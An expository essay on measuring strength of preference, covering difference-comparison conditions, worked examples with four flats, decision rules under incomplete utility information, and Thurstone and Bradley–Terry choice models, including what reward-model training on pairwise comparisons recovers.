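Adding the left sides gives u(a) − u(d), because u(b) cancels. Adding the right sides gives the same difference, because u(c) cancels. So the two statements together imply that u(a) − u(d) is larger than itself. In Scott's terms, each of the four flats appears once on the left and once on the right. On the left, a and d come from the statement about the preference for a over b, and b and c come from the other statement.

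This contradiction is easy to miss because it contains no circle. The person could order all six gaps, from largest to smallest, as ad, bd, ac, ab, cd, bc. That order is complete and transitive, fits the ranking of the flats, and contains both statements. If we extend it to losses by reversal, it also satisfies concatenation. The contradiction appears when we add the gap bc to both sides of ab ≻ cd. Adding bc after ab makes ac, and adding it before cd makes bd, so ac should be larger than bd, but the person's order puts bd first. Concatenation doesn't rule this out, because it requires the corresponding pieces to come in the same order. Pivato therefore adds a further condition, under which the order of the pieces doesn't matter. When solvability and the other conditions hold, this condition follows from them, because utilities then exist and their sum doesn't depend on the order in which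 they are added.

One extra condition handles this example, but larger sets allow longer contradictions, so Scott's condition covers lists of every length. Scott and Suppes had already shown in 1958 that no finite collection of simple conditions like reversal and concatenation, which don't require further options to exist, is enough for finite sets of every size.

### How far four flats can narrow the scale

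For four flats, we can measure the range of utilities that consistent statements leave possible. With u(a) fixed at 10 and u(d) at 0, the triangle of possible values for u(b) and u(c) has an area of 50. The statements in the table are all true of the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0.

| Statement added | New condition | Area left |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking alone | 10 > u(b) > u(c) > 0 | 50 |
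| a over b beats b over c | u(c) > 2u(b) − 10 | 25 |
| c over d beats a over b | u(b) + u(c) > 10 | 8.33 |
| c over d beats a over c | u(c) > 5 | 6.25 |

The area measures the range of utilities still possible, not how probable any of them are. After the last statement, the remaining values of (u(b), u(c)) form a small triangle with corners at (5, 5), (7.5, 5) and (10, 10).

How much a statement contributes depends on what the person has already told us. The statement that they prefer c to d more strongly than a to b removed two thirds of the remaining area. It would have removed nothing if they had already told us that they prefer c to d more strongly than a to c. The gap between a and c contains the gap between a and b, so any gap larger than the first is also larger than the second.

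Further difference comparisons among these flats cannot shrink the remaining 6.25. The ranking left five distinct questions open, and the answers in the table settle all of them. For instance, the preference for b over d must be stronger than the preference for a over b, because u(b) is above 5. Yet u(b) and u(c) can each still lie anywhere between 5 and 10. The utilities 13, 8, 7 and 0, which gave the same answers to all fifteen comparisons, become 10, 6.15, 5.38 and 0 on this scale and also lie inside the small triangle.

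This is enough for some decisions but not for others. We now know that the person should choose c rather than toss a coin between a and d, because c is worth more than 5. But a gamble with a 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of d is worth 7, and we don't yet know whether c is worth more than that.

Other people's answers can leave a larger or smaller area. If nobody answers "equally strong", the five questions allow 32 sets of answers, but only ten of them fit a utility function. Of those ten, two leave an area of 8.33, four leave 6.25 and four leave 2.08. Someone who flipped a coin for each answer would contradict themselves more than two-thirds of the time.

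Equalities narrow the range much faster because each leaves only a line of possible values. For the person with utilities 10, 9, 1 and 0, the preference for a over b is as strong as the preference for c over d, so u(c) must equal 10 − u(b), and u(b) can still lie anywhere between 6.67 and 10. Two independent equalities would fix the scale. If the preference for a over b is as strong as that for b over d, and the preference for b over c is as strong as that for c over d, the utilities must be 10, 5, 2.5 and 0, even though these flats are not evenly spaced and solvability fails. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) examines when equalities among the gaps in a finite set are enough to determine all the gaps. With n options there are n − 1 gaps between neighbours, and since the unit is arbitrary, it takes n − 2 independent equalities to fix them.

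The alternative is to add options. Suppose the interviewer finds a flat at 7.5 by taking the midpoint between a and d, then the midpoint between that and a. If the person ranks b below this flat, the one extra option halves the remaining area, from 6.25 to 3.125. This is the approximation Suppes and Winet hoped for.

### Gaps that a ranking already orders

When one gap contains the other, the ranking already determines which is larger, so comparing them removes nothing from the triangle, even at the start. Baccelli asks how many comparisons of gaps a ranking determines in this way, and what conditions those comparisons satisfy.

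Baccelli's definition covers losses as well as gains. Any gain counts as larger than any loss. One gain is larger than another if it contains the other, as ad contains bc. For losses the order is reversed, so giving up b for c is better than giving up a for d. The definition leaves the comparison of ab with cd open in 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four options. That figure makes a ranking look more informative than it is, because in 12 of the 16 settled cases one gap is a gain and the other is a loss. When both are gains or both are losses, 8 of the 12 cases are open.

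More surprisingly, the gaps a ranking does order satisfy transitivity, reversal, concatenation and the Archimedean condition, as well as Pivato's condition about the order of the pieces. Only completeness and, usually, solvability fail. Economists have treated concatenation as the condition that introduces cardinal utility. Paul Samuelson called it an "arbitrary restriction" in 1938, and Pivato writes that concatenation and its companion condition make preferences "not merely ordinal". Baccelli replies that someone with purely ordinal preferences already satisfies both conditions wherever the ranking orders the gaps. Part of this reply is less deep than it sounds, as Baccelli partly acknowledges, because these comparisons are the ones that hold for every utility function with the right order, so they must behave as differences between numbers do.

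Baccelli misleadingly claims that completeness is the only further assumption about gaps that we need to get from an ordinal to a cardinal utility function. The order ad, bd, ac, ab, cd, bc is complete and keeps every comparison that the ranking settles, but no utility function fits it. Answers to the comparisons that the ranking leaves open must also satisfy the other conditions, and the ranking can't guarantee that they do. Samuelson's objection therefore still applies to exactly those comparisons.

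Ordinalists have to give up the general claim that utility differences have no meaning without cardinal utility. They can still make the claim that matters most for measurement, that if a comparison of differences already follows from a ranking, adding it can't narrow the utilities any further.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual rankings into a group ranking nevertheless excludes this information. It assumes that the group's ranking of b and c depends only on how each member ranks b and c, so it makes no difference whether a member puts them next to each other or at opposite ends of the list. David Mayston objected in 1974 that members' rankings do order some of the gaps between options by size, and that analysts should consider using that information. Baccelli likewise argues that ordinalists who accept Arrow's assumption have some information about strength of preference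 but choose to ignore it.

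## Deciding with only some strengths known

The flat-hunter's answers are consistent with any values of b and c in a small triangle of utilities. This triangle is the consistent utility set, meaning all utility functions that agree with every statement the person has made. An adviser could pick one point in the triangle and treat it as the truth, or keep the whole triangle and recommend an option only if it is best at every point. The second approach doesn't need the completeness condition, so it also works for people who answer some questions with "I can't tell".

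### Preference systems

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) worked this approach out in detail in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*. They describe a person's answers as a preference system, written [A, R₁, R₂]. A is the set of options. R₁ contains the pair (a, b) if the person finds a at least as good as b. R₂ contains ((a, b), (c, d)) if getting a in exchange for b is at least as desirable as getting c in exchange for d. Both relations must be transitive and allow ties, but neither has to cover every case. R₂ only compares pairs that are in R₁, so we always know the direction of each preference it compares.

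These relations can have gaps for two reasons. The observer may see only some of the person's preferences, as when a company watches its customers' purchases. Or the person may not know some options well enough to compare them, like a flat-hunter who has visited a and b but has seen c only on a floor plan. Jansen and colleagues expect R₁ to be fairly full and R₂ to be sparse, because ordinary choices reveal R₁, while learning R₂ requires interview questions about hypothetical exchanges.

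A preference system is consistent if at least one function u, with values between 0 and 1, meets two conditions:

- If (a, b) is in R₁, then u(a) ≥ u(b), with equality exactly when the person is indifferent.
- If ((a, b), (c, d)) is in R₂, then u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), with equality exactly when the two exchanges are equally desirable.

We can test whether the preference system is consistent by solving one linear program. If the person prefers a to b, we require u(a) ≥ u(b) + ε. If they prefer a to b more strongly than c to d, we require u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) + ε. Ties become equations. We then choose the utilities to make ε, the margin by which every strict statement holds, as large as possible. Setting ε and all the utilities to 0 satisfies every constraint, so the program always has a solution. The preference system is consistent exactly when the largest possible ε is above 0.

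Suppose we add two statements to the ranking of the four flats, that a over b beats b over c and that c over d beats a over b. The gap between b and c must be at least ε, so the gap between a and b must be at least 2ε and the gap between c and d at least 3ε. All three gaps must fit between 0 and 1, so the largest ε is 1/6 and the answers are consistent. The earlier pair of statements that contradicted each other without forming a circle said that a over b beats c over d and that b over d beats a over c. The first requires the gap between a and b to be larger than the gap between c and d by at least ε, and the second requires the reverse, so only ε = 0 satisfies both. The program detects contradictions of any length this way, without a search through Scott's lists.

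Jansen and colleagues also let the analyst set this margin. With the worst option's utility fixed at 0 and the best at 1, the analyst chooses a number δ and keeps only the utility functions that satisfy every strict statement by at least δ. They call δ the granularity and interpret it as the smallest difference in utility that the person can notice, or as a way to keep negligible differences from affecting the decision. The largest ε is also the highest δ that the answers allow.

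### Better under every consistent utility

An act is a choice whose outcome may depend on chance, such as holding out for a. One act beats another if its expected utility is at least as high under every consistent utility function. This assumes that utilities for sure outcomes also apply to gambles. To check whether X beats Y, we use another linear program to find the smallest value that the expected utility of X minus that of Y can take under consistent utilities. If that value is not negative, X beats Y.

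The ranking alone doesn't determine whether c is better than a coin toss between a and d, because the toss is worth 5 and u(c) can be anything between 0 and 10. If we also know that the preference for c over d is stronger than the preference for a over c, then c is better, but this added information is equivalent to a choice of c over the toss.

The method is useful when the statements are about something else. Suppose we have only the two statements from the consistency test. The gap between c and d is then the largest of three gaps that add up to 10, so u(c) is above 3.33. This doesn't settle the coin toss, but it shows that c is better than a gamble with a 30% chance of a and a 70% chance of d, which is worth 3, even though the person has never compared c with any gamble.

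The rule also works when we know the probabilities only roughly. In an example adapted from Jansen and colleagues, another person ranks the flats the same way but prefers a to c more strongly than b to d. One letting agent will give them d if a new road goes ahead and a if it doesn't. A second agent will give them b if the road goes ahead and c if it doesn't. We know only that the road is no more likely to go ahead than not. The first agent is better under every consistent utility function and every permitted probability, because the possible gain, a instead of c, is larger than the possible loss, d instead of b, and at least as likely. The maximin rule ignores both the probability and the statement about strength and compares only the worst outcomes, so it would choose the second agent, because c is better than d.

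When no act beats all the others, we can still list the acts that no other act strictly beats. If we know only the ranking, that list contains both c and the coin toss. Being on the list means only that the answers give us no grounds to reject an act, not that we recommend it.

### Orders that a family of utilities can represent

Pivato starts from the order instead of the utilities, and asks when an incomplete order of exchanges contains exactly the comparisons on which every utility function in some family agrees. For example, a person who has no idea how to trade several goods off against each other might count one change as better than another only if it improves every good at least as much. Each good then supplies one utility function. Measurement error gives another example. Comparing two differences involves four utilities, so if each utility may be off by as much as ε, we can be sure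 which difference is larger only if the measured differences are more than 4ε apart.

He proves that such a family exists exactly when we could add options until the order satisfies two conditions. The first, a strong form of solvability, requires that for any starting point and any given improvement, some option offers an equal improvement from that point. The second, divisibility, requires that if a series of equal steps adds up to an improvement, each step is an improvement. Divisibility always holds for complete orders, but it can fail for an incomplete order because the person may be unable to compare a single step with no change.

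An analyst who uses all the utility functions that fit a person's comparisons can end up adding a comparison that the person did not make. Suppose x₁ is halfway between x₀ and x₂, and y₁ is halfway between y₀ and y₂. The person says that moving from x₀ to x₂ is a bigger improvement than moving from y₀ to y₂, but can't compare the move from x₀ to x₁ with the move from y₀ to y₁. The person's order satisfies reversal, concatenation and Pivato's condition about the order of the pieces. Yet in every utility function that fits, the move from x₀ to x₁ is the bigger improvement, because it is half of the larger one.

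Pivato thinks that whether this is a mistake depends on why the person declined. If the person has a complete set of preferences but lacked information about it, the added comparison must be part of that set, so adding it is right. If some comparisons have no answer even in principle, that reason for adding it doesn't apply. He also proves that with 24 or more options, an incomplete order can satisfy all three conditions even though no utility function respects all its strict comparisons. For a shortlist of flats, missing information seems more likely, and the analyst can ask the person about the implied comparison.

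### One scale or all of them

Decision analysts have developed practical methods for the same problem. MACBETH, which Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick developed in the 1990s, builds a scale from verbal grades that run from "very weak" to "extreme". Its software checks whether any scale fits the grades and, if none does, shows where they conflict. It then proposes a single scale, which the person can adjust.

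A simplified version with three grades shows one way to choose the scale. The flat-hunter earlier graded b slightly better than c, a clearly better than both, and all three much better than d. We require every gap to be at least 1 unit, and at least 1 unit larger than any gap with a lower grade, and then choose the shortest scale that fits. The gap between b and c is 1 and the gap between a and b is 2. The gap between c and d is 4, because it must be at least 1 unit larger than the 3-unit gap between a and c. The utilities of a, b, c and d are therefore 7, 5, 4 and 0, or 10, 7.1, 5.7 and 0 when rescaled to the usual length.

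This is close to the person's actual utilities of 10, 7, 6 and 0, but partly by luck, since the same grades allow c to lie anywhere between 5 and 10. Offer this person a 58% chance of a and otherwise d, which is worth 5.8. The chosen scale favours the gamble, whereas the person would rather have c. Our rule for picking the shortest scale decided that case, not anything the person said. (The consistency test produces the same scale as a by-product, because making the smallest difference as large as possible on a fixed scale amounts to making the scale as short as possible for a fixed smallest difference. A preference system just doesn't use that scale to decide.)

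GRIP, a method that José Figueira, Salvatore Greco and Roman Słowiński published in 2009, considers every utility function consistent with a person's statements. It is a form of robust ordinal regression, a family of methods for options rated on several criteria. Szeląg, Greco and Słowiński point out in *Variable Consistency Dominance-Based Rough Set Approach to Preference Learning in Multicriteria Ranking* that requiring one option to be at least as good on every criterion leaves many pairs incomparable, so the person has to add information, such as comparisons among a few options they know well. GRIP also accepts comparisons of strength of preference, either between whole options or on one criterion. In GRIP, a is necessarily preferred to b if a is at least as good as b under every consistent utility function, and possibly preferred if this holds under at least one.

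Suppose flats differ only in size (small, medium or large) and noise. GRIP assumes that the utilities from the criteria add up, so quiet is worth the same in a small flat as in a large one. The person makes two statements:

- I prefer a quiet small flat to a noisy medium one.
- Going from small to medium matters more to me than going from medium to large.

Suppose one statement means that quiet is worth more to a person than the step from a small flat to a medium one, and a second means that this step is worth more than the step from medium to large. A quiet medium flat is then necessarily preferred to a noisy large one, even though the person has not compared the two. Without the second statement, either flat could be better. Even with both statements, we can't tell whether a quiet small flat is better than a noisy large one, because that depends on whether quiet is worth more than the two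 steps together.

This approach relies heavily on the additive assumption. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, do not use it. They compare options scored on several measures, some of which give only the order of the options. One improvement counts as at least as large as another only if it is at least as large on every measure with meaningful differences, and starts no higher and ends no lower on every measure that gives only an order. This is safer than adding up criteria, but it leaves more pairs of improvements uncompared.

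Machine learning, by contrast, usually settles on one utility function. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, describe how a learner treats each comparison as a constraint on a hidden utility function and looks for the function that best satisfies the constraints. That makes sense with thousands of noisy comparisons, which no utility function is likely to satisfy in full. With a dozen careful answers from one person, many utility functions may fit perfectly, and choosing one discards information about what is still unknown.

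### Choosing the next question

If people answer without error, each answer rules out part of the consistent utility set, so a good question rules out a lot whichever way they answer. The number of possible questions is a poor guide to how many we need. Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, calculate that ten options can require 45 questions for the ranking and 4,950 for the strengths. The second figure counts each pair of options in both directions and each option paired with itself. Once the ranking is complete, only the 330 distinct questions counted earlier remain, and not all of those need to be asked.

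For four flats, there were five distinct questions and ten consistent sets of answers. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only eight cases, so some people need at least four questions. Four are always enough if we choose them in the right order. We first ask whether the preference for c over d is stronger than for a over b. If it is, we ask whether it is also stronger than for a over c. If so, the only remaining question is whether the preference for a over b is stronger than for b over c. The person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0 therefore needs three questions.

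Market researchers use the same idea in the polyhedral method, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s. The method estimates the weights a customer gives to a product's features. The researcher asks the customer to compare two products, chosen so that the answer will cut the set of possible weights roughly in half, preferably across its longest direction. But Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, note that nobody had shown that these cuts eventually narrow the weights to a single point. Halving the volume each time doesn't guarantee this, because the set can become very thin while staying long. In the example of the flats, one equality reduced the area to zero but still let u(b) lie anywhere between 6.67 and 10.

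Wei and colleagues choose the cuts first and then construct questions that produce them. They find the smallest ball that contains the remaining set and make a group of cuts at right angles to each other, one for each unknown. They prove that each group shrinks the longest distance across the set by at least a constant factor, which limits the number of questions needed to reach any chosen accuracy. As far as they know, this is the first such result for this type of method. In their experiments with feature weights, the new method converged about as well as the standard one, so its benefit there is the guarantee more than the speed.

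Their questions compare products or gambles, not differences. A difference comparison also cuts the set along a linear boundary, but with a fixed shortlist we can't put the cut wherever we like. The four flats give five possible lines, and to cut anywhere else we have to invent another flat, as with the midpoints.

Jansen and colleagues try to avoid asking about strength. One of their methods times the pairwise comparisons and assumes that a faster choice means a stronger preference. In a more ambitious version, they assume that strength is one divided by the time taken, which lets them calculate times for pairs they never asked about. If choosing a over b takes 4 seconds and b over c takes 12, then a over c should take 3, because 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. They admit that this is a rather strong assumption. It treats response time as a cardinal measure of strength, and an interruption during one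 question would distort every time calculated from it.

Their other method asks for a grade with each comparison, then has the person regrade any pairs that received the same grade. With ten options and three grades, they prove that 50 rounds are always enough. That limit is loose because it again counts each pair in both directions, and counting each of the 45 pairs once lowers it to 22. If the person split each group as evenly as possible, four rounds and 171 grades would put all 45 gaps in order, compared with up to 207 answers for sorting them by direct comparison. But the person must spread the grades out afresh in every round, so the boundaries between grades have to move between rounds and stay fixed only within each one. When we compared grades across an interview, the boundaries had to stay fixed throughout.

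When the preferences of earlier respondents are available, Jansen and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair that those respondents ranked most unanimously. This is almost the opposite of halving, since an answer we can predict usually rules out little. The approach probably makes most sense where many pairs are incomparable, because a pair that nearly everyone could rank is unlikely to get the answer "I can't say".

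### When too much stays undecided

The obvious objection to requiring every consistent utility function to agree is that an adviser will often have nothing to recommend. The ranking of the flats, for example, wasn't enough to decide even a choice involving a coin toss. Sometimes the person's answers really don't imply a recommendation, but the person still has to decide whether to sign for c.

The simplest response is to ask another question, chosen to settle the decision. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which studies how to find a gamble that several people will all accept, treats elicitation as reaching a decision with as few questions as possible, without fully learning anyone's preferences. For the coin toss, it is enough to ask whether the preference for c over d is stronger than the preference for a over c. Ordering all the gaps takes three or four questions.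 But this doesn't help someone who can't answer the question about the coin toss.

Jansen and colleagues suggest raising δ until one act comes out ahead, then asking the person whether they accept that the procedure ignores smaller differences. Raising δ removes utility functions from the set, and they prove that it never adds to the list of acts that nothing strictly beats. But it makes the procedure more decisive by pushing the utilities towards even spacing. In the ranking of the flats, if δ is a quarter of the gap between a and d, b must be at least a quarter of the way down from a, and c at least another quarter below b. So c is at most halfway up, and the coin toss is at least as good, yet the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0 would rather have c. When δ reaches one third, the only utilities left are 10, 6.67, 3.33 and 0, which nobody stated.

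The final question is supposed to prevent this. The person should refuse to ignore differences smaller than a quarter of the scale, because their preference for b over c is only a tenth of it. The procedure then makes no recommendation. But to refuse, they have to judge a difference as a fraction of the whole scale, which is the kind of judgment that difference comparisons were meant to avoid.

Another response is to limit the possible loss. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes minimax regret as a popular approach. It recommends the option whose worst possible loss, across all the consistent utility functions, is smallest. In the earlier example, two statements put u(c) between 3.33 and 10. By signing for c, the person can lose at most 1.67 compared with the toss, while by choosing the toss they can lose up to 5 compared with c, so minimax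 regret recommends c. Comparing guaranteed utilities instead would favour the toss, which is always worth 5, while c might be worth only 3.33.

Minimax regret can still choose wrongly. After all five questions, u(c) lies between 5 and 10, and a gamble with a 70% chance of a is worth 7. The rule recommends c because choosing c could lose at most 2 points, while choosing the gamble could lose up to 3. For the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0, c is worth 6, so following the rule loses 1 point, which is within the limit of 2.

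More awkwardly, the rule compares losses across different utility functions, so it needs a common unit for them. So far we have used the gap between a and d. If we instead measure the losses for the coin toss against c's lead over d, the largest possible loss is half of that lead, whether the person signs for c or chooses the toss. The rule then no longer favors either option, even though the person's answers are the same.

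## Reading strength from how often an option is chosen

Most researchers who fit utilities to comparisons ask only which option is better, not how strongly it is preferred. They assume that the answers contain some randomness and treat a more consistent choice as a sign of a larger difference in utility. If the flat-hunter picks a over b 19 times out of 20 but b over c only 15 times out of 20, the researchers infer that the flat-hunter prefers a to b more strongly than b to c.

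This requires people to sometimes answer differently when they face the same choice again, and they do. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, describes an experiment by Schmidt and Neugebauer in which 24 people faced the same 28 choices on three consecutive days. A significant share of the answers changed from day to day, even though people could say that they were indifferent. Whether this randomness measures strength of preference depends on where it comes from.

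### From handwriting to the Bradley–Terry model

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, which Gustav Fechner founded in the nineteenth century. If people notice that weight B is heavier than A as often as they notice that C is heavier than B, psychophysicists treat the two differences in sensation as equal. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) quotes an old adage that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never".

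In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone turned the adage into a probability model that needs no physical scale, so it also covers things like the quality of handwriting. According to Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a specimen looks a little better or worse each time someone examines it, and the observer picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment. Suppose the impressions of a and b vary around u(a) and u(b) in a normal distribution (the bell curve), with standard deviations σ(a) and σ(b) and correlation r. Then

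u(a) − u(b) = z × √[σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2rσ(a)σ(b)]

where z depends on how often a wins. It is 0 if a wins half the time and 1 if a wins 84% of the time.

Each pair of options gives one such equation. If r is zero and every option has its own standard deviation, four flats give six equations with six unknowns, so none is left to check the model. If all the standard deviations are equal, only three unknowns remain, and the gap is 1.41 × z in units of the common standard deviation. Thurstone recommended this equal-deviation version only for "rather coarse scaling".

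Equal choice frequencies show equal gaps between options only if the impressions of every option vary equally. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, illustrates this with three imagined specimens of handwriting, A, B and C. Judges disagree more about B than about A, and more about C than about B, with each standard deviation one and a half times the one before. B is better than A by one of A's standard deviations, and C is better than B by one of B's. The judges then pick B over A and C over B equally often, 71% of the time, although the second gap is one and a half times the first. Thurstone thought it was probably safe to assume equal variation for weights that all look alike, but not for English compositions, where he thought it unlikely. Flats seem closer to compositions, especially if the person has visited some and seen others only on a floor plan.

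The model that most people use today has a different origin. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players from tournament results. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls his paper an isolated excursion, after which the field lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952. Each option has a positive weight w, and a beats b with probability w(a)/[w(a) + w(b)], so weights of 3 and 1 mean that a wins three times out of four. Bradley and Terry advised basing any claim about differences on the logarithms of the weights, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes. If u is the logarithm of w, then

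P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(a) − u(b)])

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Its S-shaped curve, the logistic function, looks much like the one that normal noise produces.

To fit the model, we look for the utilities that give the recorded choices the highest probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices gives the likelihood. In practice, we take logarithms and minimise

L(u) = −Σ log P(winner over loser)

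where the sum runs over every recorded choice. For a single pair in which a wins k times out of n, the best-fitting gap is log[k/(n − k)], so 15 wins out of 20 give a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Developers usually train reward models by minimising the same sum, with a neural network computing the utilities.

The zero of the fitted scale is arbitrary, as on any cardinal scale, but the amount of noise fixes the unit, since doubling a gap from 1 to 2 raises the choice probability from 73% to 88%. If the flat-hunter pays more attention next week, every fitted gap will grow even though no preference has changed.

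### Large gaps look the same

Suppose the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0 follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with noise scaled so that one point of utility equals one unit in the model. The last column shows roughly how many repetitions it takes to measure each gap with a standard error of half a point.

| Preference | Gap | Probability of choosing the better flat | Expected reversals in 20 | Repetitions needed |
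|---|---|---|---|---|
| b over c | 1 | 0.731 | 5.4 | 20 |
| a over b | 3 | 0.953 | 0.95 | 89 |
| c over d | 6 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 1,622 |

With 20 repetitions, there is a 38% chance that the person never picks b over a, and a 95% chance that they never pick d over c. If neither reversal occurs, the best-fitting gap is infinite for both pairs. An analyst can conclude that both gaps are probably large, but not that one is twice the other. The gap of 10 between a and d would produce one reversal in about 22,000 repetitions.

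Intermediate options reduce the number of answers needed. If the interviewer adds a flat worth 3, halfway between c and d, measuring the two gaps of 3 and adding them takes about 354 answers instead of 1,622 for the same precision. This is a version of the ruler built from equal steps, but it estimates each step from how inconsistently the person chooses instead of asking them to judge whether two steps are equal.

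Choices that never vary create a worse problem for the theory. Nearly everyone would always choose six cents over five, and a large sum of money over nothing. If equal choice probabilities meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would add as much utility as the large sum. Davidson and Marschak call that conclusion "intuitively absurd" and avoid it by assuming that no choice probability is exactly 0 or 1. They admit they had not worked out a theory without this assumption.

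### When choice probabilities order differences

Suppose we know every choice probability exactly but don't know the shape of the noise curve. We can still ask whether the probabilities put the gaps in order, meaning that some utility function satisfies

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

If a utility function u exists whose differences order the choice probabilities, those probabilities must satisfy the quadruple condition, which requires P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d) whenever P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d). This follows because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). The condition rules out the easily missed contradiction described earlier, in which a is preferred to b more strongly than c is to d, but b is preferred to d more strongly than a is to c.

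Debreu's 1958 theorem, as Ryan states it, adds a form of solvability. If a person picks a over b at least 70% of the time and a over c at most 70% of the time, there must be some option over which they pick a exactly 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other percentage strictly between 0 and 100. Together with the quadruple condition, this guarantees that the utility function exists. Davidson and Marschak note that the resulting scale is also cardinal. So with a rich enough set of options, ordinary choices can replace difference comparisons if the probability of a choice depends only on the utility difference.

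Researchers often check a weaker condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. Davidson and Marschak tested this on triples of wagers instead of testing the quadruple condition. It guarantees that a utility function exists when there are exactly three options, but not when there are four, because the probabilities can then satisfy it on every triple and still violate the quadruple condition.

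A ceiling on the probabilities can also break the quadruple condition. In an example from Ryan, the probability of picking the better option rises with the utility difference, up to a maximum of 75%. If a is somewhat better than b, and both are far better than d, the person picks a over d and b over d exactly 75% of the time each. These equal rates would imply that a and b are equally good, yet the person picks a over b more than half the time.

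### The shape of the noise

For the four flats, the order of the choice probabilities gives only the order of the gaps in utility. As shown earlier, that order allows the utilities of b and c to lie anywhere between 5 and 10. Any more precise figure comes from the assumed noise curve.

The Bradley–Terry curve converts the three probabilities in the table into gaps of 1, 3 and 6. If we assume equal normal noise instead, the gaps are 1.2, 3.3 and 5.5, after rescaling to put a at 10 and d at 0. So c is worth 6 under Bradley–Terry and 5.5 under normal noise. The earlier gamble between a and d, with a 58% chance of a, is worth 5.8, so an analyst using Bradley–Terry would recommend c, and one assuming normal noise would recommend the gamble.

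The two curves make different predictions about the other pairs. After we fit the three neighbouring gaps, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will pick c over a in 1.8% of choices, while the normal model predicts 1.1%. Telling these apart would take around a thousand repetitions of that one question, even if we knew the other probabilities exactly.

Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes the noise normal, and didn't claim to have discovered that the noise is normal. He argued that this definition could fail, because the spacing derived from one specimen has to agree with the spacing derived from the others. He also suggested trying triangular and other distributions, and thought that showing one shape to be right might be the most fundamental discovery yet in psychological measurement. Without that proof, he kept the normal curve because it agreed closely with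 the data he had.

The choice of curve can also change what a researcher concludes about a person. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, imagine shoppers choosing among a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40 and a certain $25. They calculate utilities for one shopper who likes risk and another who dislikes it. Both shoppers have the same order of strengths of preference, and therefore of choice probabilities. If a researcher fits a normal noise curve to enough choices by a third shopper with that order, the confidence interval for that shopper's attitude to risk may be very narrow. But the interval covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the curve is wrong. Without assuming a curve, the researcher can't tell from the order of the probabilities whether the shopper likes or dislikes risk.

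Even analysts who don't specify the curve usually assume that it is the same for every pair. *Time will tell* (2018) describes this as noise whose distribution keeps its shape from pair to pair and only shifts. Under this assumption, if a beats d more often than b beats d, then a is better than b, so we can rank a and b even if nobody has compared them directly. The assumption fails in the handwriting example, where each specimen had its own noise.

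### What the fit recovers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply. If a beats b at odds of 2 to 1, and b beats c at 3 to 1, then a must beat c at 6 to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that comparison data fit the model if and only if each option can be given a single positive number such that the odds of one option beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. For language models, the options are answers, and their numbers may differ from prompt to prompt.

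One way to get such data is to draw the preferred answer and the rejected answer independently from two sources. The score of an answer is then the logarithm of how much likelier it is to come from the preferred source than from the rejected one. Suppose a developer pairs answers from a strong language model with answers from a weak one, and labels the strong model's answers as preferred. An answer that the strong model writes eight times as often as the weak one gets a score of log 8, about 2.1. These data fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, yet no person has expressed any strength of preference. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that score differences measure how much anyone cares. (If the developer instead creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit.)

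When choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training still produces scores. They define the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities in average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Pairs that appear more often in the data count more in this average. In an experiment with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues compared choices that followed the model with choices altered to break it. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. More data would not remove the second error entirely, because no Bradley–Terry model matches the altered choices.

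Because of the weighting, the fitted strengths depend on which questions the analyst asks. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of a person who picks a over b and b over c 90% of the time, but a over c only 60% of the time. The following is a Bradley–Terry fit to this person's choices if the a–b and b–c pairs appear equally often.

| How often a meets c, compared with each other pair | Fitted gap between a and c | Predicted probability of a over c |
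|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.39 | 0.99 |
| Equally often | 1.51 | 0.82 |
| Ten times as often | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The person behaves the same way in all three rows, but the fitted gap shrinks by a factor of eight.

Even when the model is right, some data make the scores harder to learn. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors. One is the margin, their term for the true difference in score between two options. (In reward-model training, "margin" more often means a difference that the training objective requires.) The learned scores still put the two options in the right order if the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the true difference, so a larger margin allows for more error.

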